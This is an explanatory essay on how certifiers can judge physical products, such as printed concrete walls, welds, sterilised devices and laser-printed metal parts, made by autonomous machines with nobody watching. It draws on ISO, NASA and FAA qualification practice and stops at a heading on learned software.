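# Certifying physical artifacts built by autonomous systems when nobody watched the process

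## What certification is, and how production can go unobserved

Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated set of requirements. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft type before airlines may fly it, and in many places a building official certifies a house before anyone may move in. These officials have usually seen only a small part of the work, so they also rely on tests of the finished object, their knowledge of the maker, and paperwork. This practice developed around human crews, whom an inspector could ask what they had done. Machines now print house walls and cut metal parts with few people nearby, so an official may have to judge an object that nobody watched being made.

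### Requirements, checks and who vouches for them

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). A *requirement* is a stated need or expectation, for instance in a regulation or a technical specification. *Testing* determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, as when a laboratory crushes a concrete cylinder and records the load at which it breaks. *Inspection* is an examination of an object to decide whether it conforms, which relies on the inspector's professional judgement where the requirement is general. An *audit* collects information about something like a factory's management system and compares it with requirements fixed in advance. *Conformity assessment* includes testing, inspection and auditing, and means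 demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, though the result may be negative.

The wording of a requirement affects what evidence can show that a product meets it. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the maker choose the material and method. A design standard specifies copper of a given gauge and diameter. A buyer can check a delivered pipe against either standard. But standards can also prescribe production methods, and compliance with a rule such as "do not pour concrete in frost" may leave nothing to measure on the finished object. A check also covers only what the requirement covers. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard for a coffee pot's cord gives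 no confidence in the heating element.

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks the object, or an outside consultant does so under the maker's control. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does, or a regulator who protects consumers. A third party is independent of the maker and has no such interest. Under these definitions, a maker issues a *declaration* and only a third party issues a *certification*. ISO/IEC have no term for a second party's statement, so many government approvals would have no name. Officials and engineers use "certification" more broadly, for a formal statement by any responsible body, and this sense is more practical for houses and aircraft. In either sense, a certification provides assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

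### Four kinds of evidence

NIST notes in another introduction to the subject that buyers cannot check some requirements just by looking at a part. For those requirements, the certifier needs evidence about the product, the process, the producer or the records.

Product evidence consists of measurements of the object itself, such as its dimensions, its weight, or the pressure at which it leaked. It concerns the actual object that someone will use, and an independent laboratory can gather it without trusting the maker, but it covers only what the instruments can measure.

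Process evidence comes from watching the work, in person or through instruments. An inspector who watches a crew tie steel bars together can see work that the concrete will later hide, but only during the visit. According to *Mandatory inspections* (2021), the Australian Building Codes Board's model guidance for Australia's states and territories, inspectors often make too few visits, and some review only part of the construction.

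A certifier can also look at the producer, for example by checking whether a welder has passed a skills test or an auditor has approved a factory's quality system. Carnahan and Phelps treat the certification of personnel and of management systems separately from the certification of products. The distinction matters because a competent producer can still make a faulty product. Evidence about the producer raises or lowers a certifier's confidence that an object is sound, even if nobody has examined it.

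People who were not there are left with records, such as cement delivery notes, temperature logs and signed inspection sheets. A record passes on an observation that a person or an instrument made about one of the other three. It is at best as good as that observation, and it is worse if someone wrote it carelessly or lost part of it.

Certifiers accept some of these kinds of evidence in place of others. The Australian guidance gives the example of a bathroom pod, a complete bathroom built in a factory and shipped to an apartment block. If the pod is a certified product, the building surveyor need not inspect it, though the Board suggests considering a check after installation. If it is not certified, and its construction includes stages on the mandatory list, the surveyor must inspect it during construction and again at installation. The surveyor may rely on an examination that someone else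 has carried out.

### Building with few people present

Cleora, a 55-acre development at Salida, Colorado, is one of the larger attempts to build houses by machine. Its printers move a nozzle along the outline of a house, laying down concrete in layers. In July 2026, *Robots build one of world’s largest printed neighbourhoods* (Quirke, 2026) reported that 106 homes were planned, 65 of them to be printed by two "autonomous" systems from the Californian firm RIC Robotics. *One of the Nation’s Largest 3D-Printed Residential Communities Advances in Salida* (Mile High CRE) reports 106 plots with 172 separate units, both printers at work, and seven homes complete. True North, the project's dedicated printing contractor, was still building the shell of its first model home, and most of the autonomous printing is still to come. The seven completed homes therefore probably came from an earlier contractor.

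The clearest account of what people do there is a year older and comes from The Colorado Sun (2025). It describes the contractor VeroTouch printing with a different make of machine. The forms for one house's foundation were a job for "one day and three guys". People judged whether the concrete was fit for the machine to place. During the fifth layer, a technician noticed that the concrete was wrong and stopped the arm. The temperature had risen from 58°F to 80°F since the start of the day, and the mix had become too dry. Other workers grabbed buckets to catch the overflow. Another employee followed weather data at the batch plant, where he could adjust the recipe. VeroTouch was still developing a weather system to work with the printer. Roofing, windows and doors came after the printing.

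*Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a "dark factory" as a plant so thoroughly automated that it could in theory run without lights or human labour. But at Baosteel's dark factory in Shanghai, operators in control rooms still step in every 30 minutes, rather than every three as before, according to eWeek's *China Bets on AI and Robots to Protect Its Factory Edge*.

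Shenyang Machine Tool, in north-eastern China, comes closer to an empty factory floor. *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (邹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a hall where more than ten huge machining centres run by themselves. Carts on rails deliver the workpieces, and the finished parts go on to cleaning, buffer storage and inspection with little human handling. The night inspector sits in a monitoring room at the side of the hall and watches machine temperatures, spindle condition, workpiece positions and energy use on a screen. Before the conversion, each worker minded one or two machines and loaded them by hand.

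For *探访“黑灯工厂”* (2026), also for Xinhua, 武 and 洪 visited the same works at ten at night and saw hardly anyone. They also visited an ore-processing plant of the steel group Ansteel, where staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. Both articles rely heavily on what the companies told the reporters. In a smaller European trial in 2024, Gillette's Berlin factory ran machinery for four hours overnight with no technicians on site, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026).

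Shenyang can work this way partly because of what it makes. One of its lines produces lathe beds, the heavy bases on which a lathe's other parts slide, and an inspector can measure a bed's flatness just as well in the morning as at midnight. Concrete walls are harder to inspect after they are built.

### A printed wall with one weak joint

Suppose a printer builds a concrete wall 2.4 metres high in layers two centimetres thick, which makes 120 layers and 119 joints. Steel bars run up inside it. On a warm afternoon the printer pauses after layer 70 for most of an hour. The top of that layer dries out, and layer 71 bonds to it poorly. The other 118 joints are sound.

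The wall is imaginary, but the conditions described are ordinary. At Salida, a fresh layer took about 30 minutes to become firm enough to support more, the heat dried out the mix, and a technician halted the arm mid-job. He was right to halt it, and The Colorado Sun mentions no weak joint as a result, though a halt can cause one.

The weak joint does little harm under the weight of a roof, because the load presses the layers together. It becomes dangerous when wind or an earthquake pushes the wall sideways, which can make the joint slide or open. The steel bars crossing the joint then have to hold the wall together, so their number and position matter a great deal, but the bars are also out of sight.

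### How the process can go unobserved

A process is unobserved if there is no trustworthy evidence of what happened during it. The pause after layer 70 can go unobserved in four ways.

Production can go unobserved when nobody is present and the printer runs without a camera or a log. An empty site alone does not make the work unobserved, because people can monitor or inspect it remotely. Ansteel's operators monitor their plant from two kilometres away, and the Australian Building Codes Board accepts virtual inspections of building work.

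Production can also go unobserved when sensors run but nobody reads their data. The printer stored the starting time of every layer, and the file shows a gap of most of an hour between layers 70 and 71. Someone can still find that gap next week, as long as the file survives unaltered, but it will be too late to stop the printer from adding layer 71, and 50 layers will already lie on top of the bad one.

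The record may also be missing. A technician might notice that the printer paused, roughen and wet the surface before restarting, and write nothing down. Or the contractor might wipe the logs when the printer goes to its next job. Without records, a certifier who arrives later cannot tell whether the crew was careful. The Australian Board lists how defects and their repairs are documented among its concerns about ordinary building inspection.

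Last, the record may be false. The file may show a new layer starting every ten minutes all afternoon because somebody copied the previous day's data or because the software filled a gap with expected values. This is worse than a missing record, because a certifier who finds a complete and tidy folder has no reason to look for the other evidence they would seek if the folder were empty.

An autonomous printer may leave far more data than a human crew and still leave the joint unobserved. It could log its nozzle's position many times a second, while three people with buckets may write down almost nothing. But a perfect trace of the nozzle establishes only that the nozzle followed the plan, not that the concrete stuck. The readings on the Shenyang screens are mostly about the machines too, and the plant inspects the parts in a separate step. The technician at Salida was looking at the concrete,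 knew what it ought to look like, and had the authority to stop the work. For that one layer, his glance was better process evidence than a detailed log of nozzle positions.

If the maker's machine writes the log and the maker's server stores it, the log is first-party evidence in ISO/IEC's sense, whatever its size. An outside consultant under the maker's control does not count as independent, so a sensor under the maker's control should not either. A large log still has one advantage over a crew's memory, because an outsider can compare it with facts the maker does not control, such as the cement supplier's delivery times or the temperatures at a nearby weather station.

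### What an inspector can still see

An inspector can check the finished wall's position, height and thickness, where its openings are, whether it stands upright, and whether its surface has cracked. If the builder left the layers exposed, the inspector can also count them and might notice one that slumped. But the layers may be covered. One of the two printed houses that VeroTouch completed in nearby Buena Vista has smooth finished walls inside, and a visitor told The Colorado Sun that she preferred them.

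Once concrete covers the steel, instruments can still detect the metal, but no one can see how many bars there are, how thick they are, or whether the concrete closed around them. The Australian guidance therefore makes reinforcement a separate inspection stage for buildings at every level of complexity. That inspection is easy to arrange for a conventional wall because the steel is exposed before the pour.

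The joints have no comparable moment. The next layer covers each of the 119 surfaces, often within minutes. An inspector who stood there for all 119 could see whether a surface looked dry, but could not measure the strength of the bond, because the concrete has not yet hardened. Once it has, the joint is inside the wall, and the direct way to measure its strength is to cut a piece out and pull it apart. Engineers call a process a "special process" when later inspection cannot fully verify its result, and the printing of this wall appears to be one.

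## Processes whose results cannot be checked afterwards

Factories used special processes, whose results cannot be checked afterwards, long before 3D-printed construction. Common examples are welding, hardening gears and sterilising syringes. Quality standards require manufacturers to test these processes in advance and control them during the work.

### What the standards require

ISO 9001 is ISO's general standard for quality management, and AS9100 repeats its text with additions for the aerospace industry. Clause 8.5.1, *Control of Production and Service Provision*, requires the maker to validate, and periodically revalidate, any process whose output "cannot be verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement". In this step, which welding engineers call qualification, the maker runs the process within stated limits, tests the output, and shows that the results conform.

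AS9100 calls processes whose results cannot be checked afterwards "special processes". Its clause 8.5.1.2, *Validation and Control of Special Processes*, requires a maker to set criteria for approving the process and conditions for keeping the approval, use approved equipment and premises, employ qualified people, follow set methods for doing and monitoring the work, and keep records.

These rules are current. ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026, and it keeps the requirement to validate, according to *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, a comparison by the consultancy Advisera. IAQG (2026), the aerospace industry's quality group, still listed the 2016 edition of AS9100 in February. Reyes (2026) reported in *AS9100 to IA9100* that that edition's successor had not appeared by mid-July.

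Makers of medical devices follow ISO 13485, which became part of US device regulation on 2 February 2026, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Quality Management System Regulation*. The standard's clause 7.5.6, *Validation of processes for production and service provision*, applies to more than processes whose results cannot be checked. It covers any process whose output "cannot be or is not verified", so that faults appear only when someone is using the product.

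Suppose a company makes plastic tubing for catheters and could measure the bore of every tube but measures none. The wording in ISO 9001 covers processes whose output *cannot* be verified, so it does not apply here, but under ISO 13485 the company must still validate the process. The difference between output that cannot be verified and output that simply was not verified matters even more to a certifier who arrives after an unobserved run, because the certifier can still measure the tubes but could not check a property that is impossible to measure on a finished piece.

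A result may be classed as uncheckable because checking it would destroy the product, or would be too difficult or expensive. For example, pulling a weld apart shows how strong it was but leaves it unusable. LRQA, a certification company, treats the likely need for a destructive test as the mark of a special process. ISO (2016), a standard on welding equipment, covers cases where later inspection cannot "readily or economically" document the result.

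GHTF's *Quality Management Systems* (2004), guidance from a group of medical device regulators and manufacturers, gives a decision tree for whether to validate a process. The maker first asks whether the output can be verified and, if so, whether verification alone would remove unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost. If both answers are yes, the maker verifies the output and keeps the process under ordinary control. Otherwise the maker validates the process, or redesigns the product or the process so that a simple check is enough.

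### What a weld hides

In arc welding, an electric arc melts metal from a rod or wire along with the edges of two pieces of steel, and the molten pool solidifies into a joint. A thick joint needs several runs, each laid on top of the last, like the layers of the printed wall. An inspector can see whether the top run is even and the right size, but ISO's *Quality requirements for fusion welding of metallic materials* (2024) classes welding as a special process because testing cannot always verify the final result.

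Lack of fusion occurs when molten weld metal freezes against the plate, or against an earlier run, without melting into it. *Weld defects/imperfections in welds*, from the British welding research organisation TWI, lists causes such as a joint too narrow for the torch, dirty surfaces, and too much speed for the current. Too high a current or too low a speed is also a mistake, because the molten metal then floods ahead of the arc. Ultrasound and X-rays can detect lack of fusion below the surface, so an inspector has some chance of finding it later.

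Hydrogen cracking is harder to catch because the crack may not exist yet when the inspector looks. Moisture in the flux, or oil, rust or paint on the steel, puts hydrogen into the weld. According to TWI's *Defects*, a crack also requires a hard, brittle structure in the steel and tension across the joint, which builds up as the weld cools and contracts. Most of the hydrogen gradually escapes, but some moves towards the most stressed spots, as TWI explains elsewhere, so its concentration there can keep rising after the weld has cooled, until the steel cracks.

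An inspection an hour after welding could be accurate and still miss a crack that forms overnight. The British and European standard for arc welding generally requires a wait of at least 16 hours before final inspection, according to TWI's *Which standards stipulate delay time before inspecting welds?*. The usual advice was once to wait 48 hours, but SteelConstruction.info, a guidance site, now recommends more discretion.

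Steel can also turn brittle without cracking. The heat-affected zone is the band of metal beside a weld that became very hot but did not melt. If it cools quickly, it can harden and become brittle. The risk is greater in steel with more carbon and in thick plate, which draws the heat away faster. This brittleness leaves no gap that ultrasound could detect. Engineers measure toughness with the Charpy test, in which a heavy pendulum strikes a notched specimen. CWB Group's *What is Toughness in the Properties of a Weld?* classes the test as destructive. Hardness is easier to measure, but it has no simple relationship to toughness, according to TWI's *Hardness, microstructure and toughness in steel HAZ*.

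Hidden flaws and brittle metal are especially dangerous together. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, engineers found brittle fractures in many welded joints between the beams and columns of steel buildings. The Uniform Building Code had prescribed this very connection for earthquake zones, according to SAC Joint Venture's *State of the Art Report on Welding and Inspection*. *Fractured welds stir not debate* reports that the manufacturer of the weld metal blamed poor workmanship, while others blamed the metal's low toughness, which would let even a minor defect start a fracture.

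Inspectors had reported many small defects at the roots of the welds as earthquake damage, but SAC Joint Venture later judged that these were more likely construction defects. They could be detected only with ultrasound or by removing the steel backing strip behind the weld, so they had probably gone unnoticed for years while people worked in the buildings.

### How welders control what they cannot see

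The main document is the welding procedure specification, a written recipe for one type of joint. TWI's *Welding procedure* describes how a manufacturer gets one approved. The manufacturer drafts a preliminary version, and a competent welder follows it to make a test weld. Someone records how the welder made it, and a laboratory examines the piece and tests its mechanical properties, which usually means cutting it up. If an examiner approves the record, the manufacturer uses it to write the final specification, and then bases the shop's work instructions on that specification.

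The approval holds only while certain settings, called essential variables, stay within stated limits. If one changes beyond its limit, the manufacturer must make and test a new weld. Essential variables include the type of steel, the welding process, the range of thicknesses and sometimes the position of the joint. Some standards accept documented experience with the same type of joint instead of a test weld, and the American code AWS D1.1 allows ready-made procedures without one, within set limits.

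Heat is a good example of why the limits have two sides. Engineers calculate the heat that goes into each millimetre of weld from the voltage *V*, the current *A* in amperes, the speed *S* in millimetres per minute, and an efficiency factor *k*:

heat input (kJ/mm) = *k* × *V* × *A* × 60 / (1000 × *S*)

At 25 volts, 200 amperes, a speed of 300 millimetres per minute and an efficiency of 0.8, the weld receives 0.8 kilojoules of heat per millimetre. If the torch moves twice as fast, the heat falls to 0.4 kilojoules per millimetre, and the steel beside the weld cools faster and hardens. More heat keeps that steel softer but makes a bigger bead. Hydrogen takes longer to escape from a bigger bead, so the weld metal itself is more likely to crack.

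A qualification can miss defects if its list of essential variables is incomplete. *Hydrogen Cracking* (Hart, 1999) gives the example of the Moomba to Sydney pipeline, which originally had walls 8.5 millimetres thick. In 1982 the owners replaced one section with 17.5-millimetre pipe, and fine cracks formed inside the new welds. Hart attributes the cracks mainly to the increase in thickness, which went beyond the industry's experience, and asks why the qualification tests gave no warning. The testers may have used only X-rays, which rarely show cracks at that angle. Or the test welds may have had no cracks, because the workshop differed from the field in some way that nobody had identified as essential.

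A workshop test can easily leave out things that field crews do to a pipe, such as lowering it while the weld is only partly finished, which strains the joint. British Gas eventually developed a full-scale test that included the lowering. Hart considered the general welding standards inadequate for pipelines because they did not recognise all the factors that mattered in the field.

The welder then makes a test piece under the conditions of the approved procedure, and passing also qualifies the welder for joints that count as easier. Under the European rules, the employer or an examiner can confirm every six months that the welder is still doing successful work of that kind. The welder also takes a new test every three years or has two recent welds tested every two years. Under a third option, the welder needs no retest while staying with the same employer, provided that employer has a verified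 quality programme and documents acceptable welds.

Where the contract or the product's standard calls for approval, the European rules require it of the people who set or adjust automatic welding equipment, including robots, but not of those who only load and unload parts. Setters can go six years between tests, and a test of their welding knowledge is recommended but not compulsory. The American code ASME IX requires approval for operators of both mechanised and automatic equipment. In either system, a setter's test does not cover the skill of moving the torch, as a hand welder's test does. More therefore depends on the procedure and the machine, and a controller that learns to change its own settings would leave even less for the setter's test to cover.

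During production, someone has to make sure the settings stay within the limits. The instruments must also be accurate, so ISO's 2016 standard sets rules for calibrating the equipment that controls welding variables. If an ammeter reads ten per cent high, an operator who sets 200 amperes gets only about 182, and the heat input in the example above is 0.73 instead of 0.8.

According to TWI, steel that a crane has lifted with magnets can stay magnetised and bend the welding arc away from one side of the joint. The log might then accurately show the right current and speed for a weld that has not fused.

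### Why nobody tests every syringe for sterility

Sterilisation has the same problem. A common target is a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶, meaning at most a one-in-a-million chance that an item still carries a living microbe. To test an item, a technician has to open it and see whether anything grows, and the item can't be used afterwards.

Suppose a steriliser is working badly and leaves one item in a thousand contaminated, when the permitted rate is one in a million. A technician who tests 20 items has about a 98 per cent chance (0.999²⁰) of finding them all sterile. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the steriliser meets the permitted rate, the technician would have to test about three million items without finding a contaminated one. *Sterile Packaging*, an article in the device makers' trade magazine MD+DI, calls testing for such failures at the end of the process difficult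 and not very useful.

So makers test the steriliser under harder conditions. Patel (2020), in *Reprocessing Validations*, a presentation from a commercial laboratory, describes the method for steam. Technicians put a million very heat-resistant bacterial spores where steam has most trouble reaching, such as in narrow channels, and run half the normal cycle. If none survive, the half cycle has cut the number from 10⁶ to about one or lower. The other half should cut it by the same factor again, to roughly 10⁻⁶. This last figure is inferred rather than observed, and it is right only if the second half kills the same proportion as the first and the microbes on real products are no tougher than the test spores.

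This evidence concerns the steriliser, but each load also needs its own evidence. FDA's *Sterilization Process Controls* tells inspectors to confirm that the maker validated the process and to check production records for runs where settings went out of tolerance.

### The argument and its weakest step

Those two tasks correspond to two steps in the argument that makers and certifiers use for any special process:

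1. Nobody can measure the property on the finished product without destroying it.
2. If the settings stay within certain limits, the product has the property.
3. During this run, the settings stayed within those limits.
4. Therefore this product has the property.

The conclusion follows from the second and third statements alone. That the property is hidden only explains why anyone needs the argument.

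Qualification supports the link between settings and property by generalising from test pieces. The generalisation can be wrong if a setting that nobody thought essential turns out to matter, as the Moomba pipeline suggests. But a maker can strengthen the evidence at any time by making more test pieces, and an outsider can repeat the tests.

The claim that the settings stayed within their limits is different, because it is about a single run. A maker could qualify a welding procedure on a thousand test pieces and still not know what happened at a particular joint. Only evidence from that run can settle the claim, whether from a witness, an instrument or some trace in the product. If the process was unobserved, only the product is left, and for a hidden property it usually carries too little trace. In that case the qualification gives no reason to say the weld is good, although it may be.

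One missed step can be enough to ruin a weld. In 1970, nearly complete pipework at a site in the Middle East broke at a weld while full of pressurised gas. The gas caught fire and 17 men burned to death. Hart traces the fracture to a hydrogen crack from a repair. In this kind of welding, crews normally lay a second, hot run soon after the first, which softens the steel before it can crack. The repair had no such run. Inspectors had X-rayed the weld, but the crack lay at too sharp an angle to show up. A reliable record of each run and its time could have revealed the omission.

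The pause after layer 70 of the printed wall is a similar case. Suppose the contractor had qualified the printer with a limit of 30 minutes between layers. An intact log would show that this joint exceeded the limit, but without it the certifier knows only that the printer was qualified and can't tell whether it stayed within the limit.

Records are often not lost at random. A power cut that stops the logger may also stop the pump, and a crew in trouble has less time to write things down, so the unrecorded runs are likely to include more than their share of bad ones. Even if the printer kept within its limits in 990 of its last 1,000 recorded runs, the contractor can't conclude that an unrecorded run is 99 per cent likely to be fine unless the records were lost at random.

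### "You cannot inspect quality into a product"

You cannot inspect quality into a product, because by the time an inspector sees it, its quality is already there, good or bad. W. Edwards Deming, who often gets credit for this maxim, attributed it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to Harold F. Dodge, who had developed sampling inspection methods at Bell Telephone Laboratories decades earlier. ISO applies the same idea to welding: "The quality of the weld is manufactured into the product, not inspected."

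The maxim is hard to dispute about manufacturing, since measuring a shaft does not make it rounder, but it is less convincing about what an inspector can know. If a badly run workshop makes three shafts in ten too thick, an inspector can gauge every shaft and scrap the thick ones, so that every shaft that leaves has the right diameter. The workshop wastes a lot of steel, which is a good reason to improve the process, but the customer can trust the diameter without knowing anything about the process. Deming also allowed for exceptions such as complicated integrated circuits, whose makers could not avoid producing some duds and so had to separate the good ones from the bad.

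GHTF gives several examples where checking the output may be enough, including cutting by hand, wiring harnesses, and the colour and acidity of solutions. An inspector can measure a cut piece, send a current through each wire, or test a solution's acidity without knowing who made it or how. Checking the output may also be enough for the flatness of the lathe beds from the unattended hall at Shenyang.

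GHTF puts computer-controlled cutting in a separate group of processes, whose output may be verifiable but which manufacturers may still choose to validate for business reasons. It also advises manufacturers to validate the software used in a process even when someone can check the output.

The inspection has to be trustworthy as well. LRQA counts non-destructive testing as a special process, along with welding and soldering. When an ultrasound operator reports no cracks, others may be unable to confirm the result without cutting the part open, so the operator needs qualifications and calibrated equipment, just as a welder does.

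Inspection can verify some properties of a product but not others. LRQA points out that nobody can verify the strength of a soldered joint without pulling the joint apart. If nobody observed the soldering in a wiring harness, an inspector with a meter can still certify that every wire runs to the right pin, but not that the joints will survive years of vibration.

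## Qualifying an autonomous machine instead of watching it

A metal 3D printer in effect makes a very large number of small welds and covers almost all of them with more metal. In laser powder bed fusion, the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, and a laser melts the areas that will belong to the part. The platform then drops by one layer's thickness, and the cycle repeats for hours or days. Aviation and space authorities expect the maker to test the machine beforehand, keep its settings fixed, and continue testing what it produces, rather than have someone watch it run.

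Yang, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing*, give an example of how small risks add up. If each layer has a 1.14 per cent chance of containing a defect, a part with 100 layers has a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.9886¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. To bring that down to 10 per cent, the maker would have to cut the chance per layer to about 0.1 per cent. Many parts have far more than 100 layers. The calculation treats the layers as independent, but melting one layer can repair a defect in the layer below, and a defect can spoil the layers above it.

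### Freezing the process

NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) contains 115 requirements for printed parts, mainly for crewed spacecraft. NASA ranks parts by what would happen if they failed. Class A includes parts whose failure could be catastrophic or end the mission, while the failure of a class C part would be a minor inconvenience. The maker defines the process by its powder, build settings and the treatment of the metal afterwards. Each qualification covers one machine, identified by serial number.

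In *Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing Process for Aircraft Engine Parts* (2023), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that a process may have more than 100 settings but that far fewer may matter. The FAA calls those that matter "key process variables", the counterpart of a welder's essential variables. Once the maker has found safe limits for them by experiment, it has a "frozen process", and any change to a key variable requires further qualification. The guidance, which the FAA still lists as active, is voluntary, but a maker who uses it must follow it in all important respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states its position in *Additive Manufacturing* (2025), the fourth issue of a memorandum that covers aircraft, engines and propellers.

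To qualify a process for NASA's more critical metal parts, the maker builds specimens at the extremes of the allowed settings and cuts them open. Someone then examines at least six square centimetres of metal at 50 times magnification or more. The specimens must include places where defects are likely, such as the zone where two lasers overlap or the layer where the machine restarted after a pause. Unmelted powder and pores wider than a tenth of a millimetre can be grounds for rejection. Defects that do not measurably weaken the metal can also be grounds for rejection, because they may mean the machine is badly tuned.

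The printer's manufacturer can keep the settings secret. NASA accepts a locked settings file if the maker records its name and its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so a certifier who can't read the file can still confirm that it is the one that passed the tests.

### Keeping the machine qualified

A companion standard on equipment, which NASA (2026) revalidated in January, sets out how a machine gains and loses its qualification. The maker must calibrate the lasers and optics at least every 90 days and all other systems at least every 180 days. If a calibration finds a laser outside its limits, the maker must document a nonconformance for every part built since the last calibration, and someone must decide what to do with those parts, some of which may already have shipped.

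A machine also loses its active qualification if someone moves it, replaces a critical component, or updates its software or firmware. To restore the qualification, the maker resolves the problem, confirms the calibration, builds and tests a set of specimens, and records these steps in the machine's log. The log must also include changes to the software that slices a computer model into layers, because a new version can alter the build in unintended ways.

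Qualifying one machine does not automatically qualify another. The FAA wants a separate validation for each printer, even if the settings are identical. Yang and colleagues explain that slight variations in beam intensity and diameter can make results differ between machines and between places in the same machine.

Automated machines still need qualified people. NASA requires operators to hold training certificates because the process depends heavily on what they do, from preparing the build file to removing the finished part.

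### How strong the printed metal is

Designers need strength figures for metal made by this process, since the same alloy may behave differently when cast or forged. For tensile strength, NASA wants results from at least five lots of powder and ten lots of builds and heat treatments before a maker can use the figures for parts of every class. The design figure is much lower than the average. For the shear strength of printed plastics, for example, it is a value that 99 per cent of the material should exceed, with 95 per cent confidence.

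The FAA asks for specimens from several builds, positions, heights, orientations and thicknesses. The maker then subtracts a "debit" for features that weaken the real part. Suppose smooth, solid specimens survive a repeated stress of 400 megapascals, but specimens with the rough surface of an internal channel survive only 300. The designer must use 300 wherever the part keeps that rough surface.

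According to Ashforth's slide presentation *Regulations for AM*, US engine rules explicitly require process control only for life-limited parts, which operators must retire after a set period of use. But general US production rules require it for all engine components, including less critical ones.

### A plan for each part

A qualified process can still produce a bad part if the design is difficult to print. For class A and B parts, NASA must approve a plan that states which process the maker will use, where the test pieces will go, and which areas inspectors can and cannot reach. If the soundness of any region depends on process control alone, the plan also identifies that region as a risk that needs further thought.

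The maker then builds and evaluates a trial part. If a review panel is satisfied, the entire build becomes fixed. Nobody may add, remove or rearrange a part, a support or a test piece without written approval from the organisation responsible for the design, because a neighbouring object can change how heat flows and how long the laser takes to return to the same spot.

NASA treats any unplanned pause as a nonconformance. The maker may restart only under a procedure that has already passed tests, with criteria such as the length of the stop, how far the platform has cooled, and the condition of the last layer. Under a comparable rule, the pause after layer 70 of the printed concrete wall would have been documented as a problem instead of left as a gap in a file.

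### What a coupon shows about the part beside it

A witness coupon is a test piece that the machine makes in the same build as the part. The maker gives it the same heat treatment and then usually pulls it apart. A class A metal part from a stand-alone build needs at least six coupons for tensile strength and two for fatigue, plus one or two for examining the metal's structure. In powder bed fusion, the maker also adds a coupon as tall as the build, and inspectors can examine this coupon if something unusual happened.

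NASA compares coupon test results with past results as well as with a minimum strength. Suppose earlier coupons averaged 1,000 megapascals with a standard deviation of 10, and the design needs 900. If six new coupons average 950, all six may pass the minimum, but something in the process has probably changed, and the part built beside them may have a weakness that the coupons only partly show.

A control chart plots test results in production order, with limits on either side of the normal value, so that a slow drift becomes visible. Machines with a continuous record of this kind need only four tensile coupons per build and no fatigue coupons, but the maker must periodically run a larger evaluation build. A result outside the limits calls for an investigation but does not prove that anything went wrong. If results follow a normal distribution and the limits are three standard deviations from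 the average, about 0.27 per cent of results fall outside by chance, which is roughly one false alarm in 100 builds with four coupons each.

Coupons work well for detecting changes that affect the whole build, such as contaminated powder or a weak laser, but NASA warns that they may miss a local or brief loss of control. For example, if the laser weakens for ten seconds while melting the part and recovers before it reaches the coupon, the coupon will not show the resulting flaw in the part.

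The coupon can also mislead because it differs from the part. It is often a solid bar with a machined surface, while the part may have thin walls and rough channels. An overhanging section sits on loose powder, which carries heat away more slowly than solid metal, so it cools differently from a bar standing on the platform. Position also matters because the beam may be weaker near the edge of the plate. NASA therefore fixes the coupons' positions, and it usually has them pulled vertically, across the layers, because a faulty process tends to show first in that direction. The FAA wants destructive sampling to cover every build position over time.

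Test pieces that match the part more closely cost more. For a heat exchanger whose thin walls nobody can inspect, the maker can print a small section of the same walls alongside the exchanger and cut that section open. For class A parts that combine high stress with high printing risk and incomplete inspection, NASA requires the maker to evaluate one extra complete part for every six that will fly.

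When nobody watched a build, a test coupon gives the certifier evidence that a prior qualification can't, because the coupon went through the same run as the part. If the log is lost, the coupon still carries some trace of the powder, the laser and the furnace. It is useful only if the certifier can establish that it came from that build and went through the same furnace cycle.

### Watching the build with sensors

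Sensors can follow the build layer by layer. A camera photographs each layer before and after melting, and the images may show a streak where the blade spread too little powder. A melt-pool sensor measures light or heat from the pool of molten metal, and its readings change if the laser delivers too much or too little energy. An acoustic sensor picks up vibrations, including the sharp sound of a crack. Yang and colleagues stress that a defect can end up sealed inside the part if nobody corrects it promptly, and that a later scan may find it but cannot help to repair it.

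An alarm is only a sign of a possible flaw. To measure a sensor's accuracy, a maker can print test parts, record where the alarms occurred, and then look for flaws by cutting the parts up or by X-ray tomography, which combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. This gives a detection rate (the share of real flaws that set off an alarm) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound places that did). But according to the FAA, places where the metal failed to fuse may be only one or two layers thick, so tomography can miss one and make a correct alarm look false.

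Suppose four of a part's 2,000 layers have a serious flaw, and a sensor detects 90 per cent of flawed layers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. It will flag about 24 layers, of which about 20 are sound. The alarms are still useful, because an inspector can concentrate on 24 layers instead of 2,000. But if the sensor misses each flaw independently, it has only a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of catching all four. A maker who X-rayed only the flagged layers would overlook at least one flaw in about a third of such parts.

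NASA encourages makers to collect process monitoring data and use it to direct inspections. Before a maker can use the data to measure a part's quality, the sensor must pass the same kind of qualification as an ultrasound or X-ray method. The maker must understand the physics of the signal, prove a causal link between the signal and a particular defect, and show how reliably the sensor detects that defect. Even then, the data can only supplement inspection. The FAA likewise lists process monitoring as one source of evidence, along with inspection, load tests and periodic destructive examination.

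This caution is reasonable even for a sensitive sensor, because the sensor measures the metal before it is finished. The next laser pass may close a pore that triggered an alarm, and a crack may open during cooling or heat treatment, after the camera has stopped recording. In 2021, NASA also saw no way to rule out every kind of failure through process control, so it requires inspection of the full surface and volume of class A parts, with any gaps in coverage documented.

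### When learned software runs the printer

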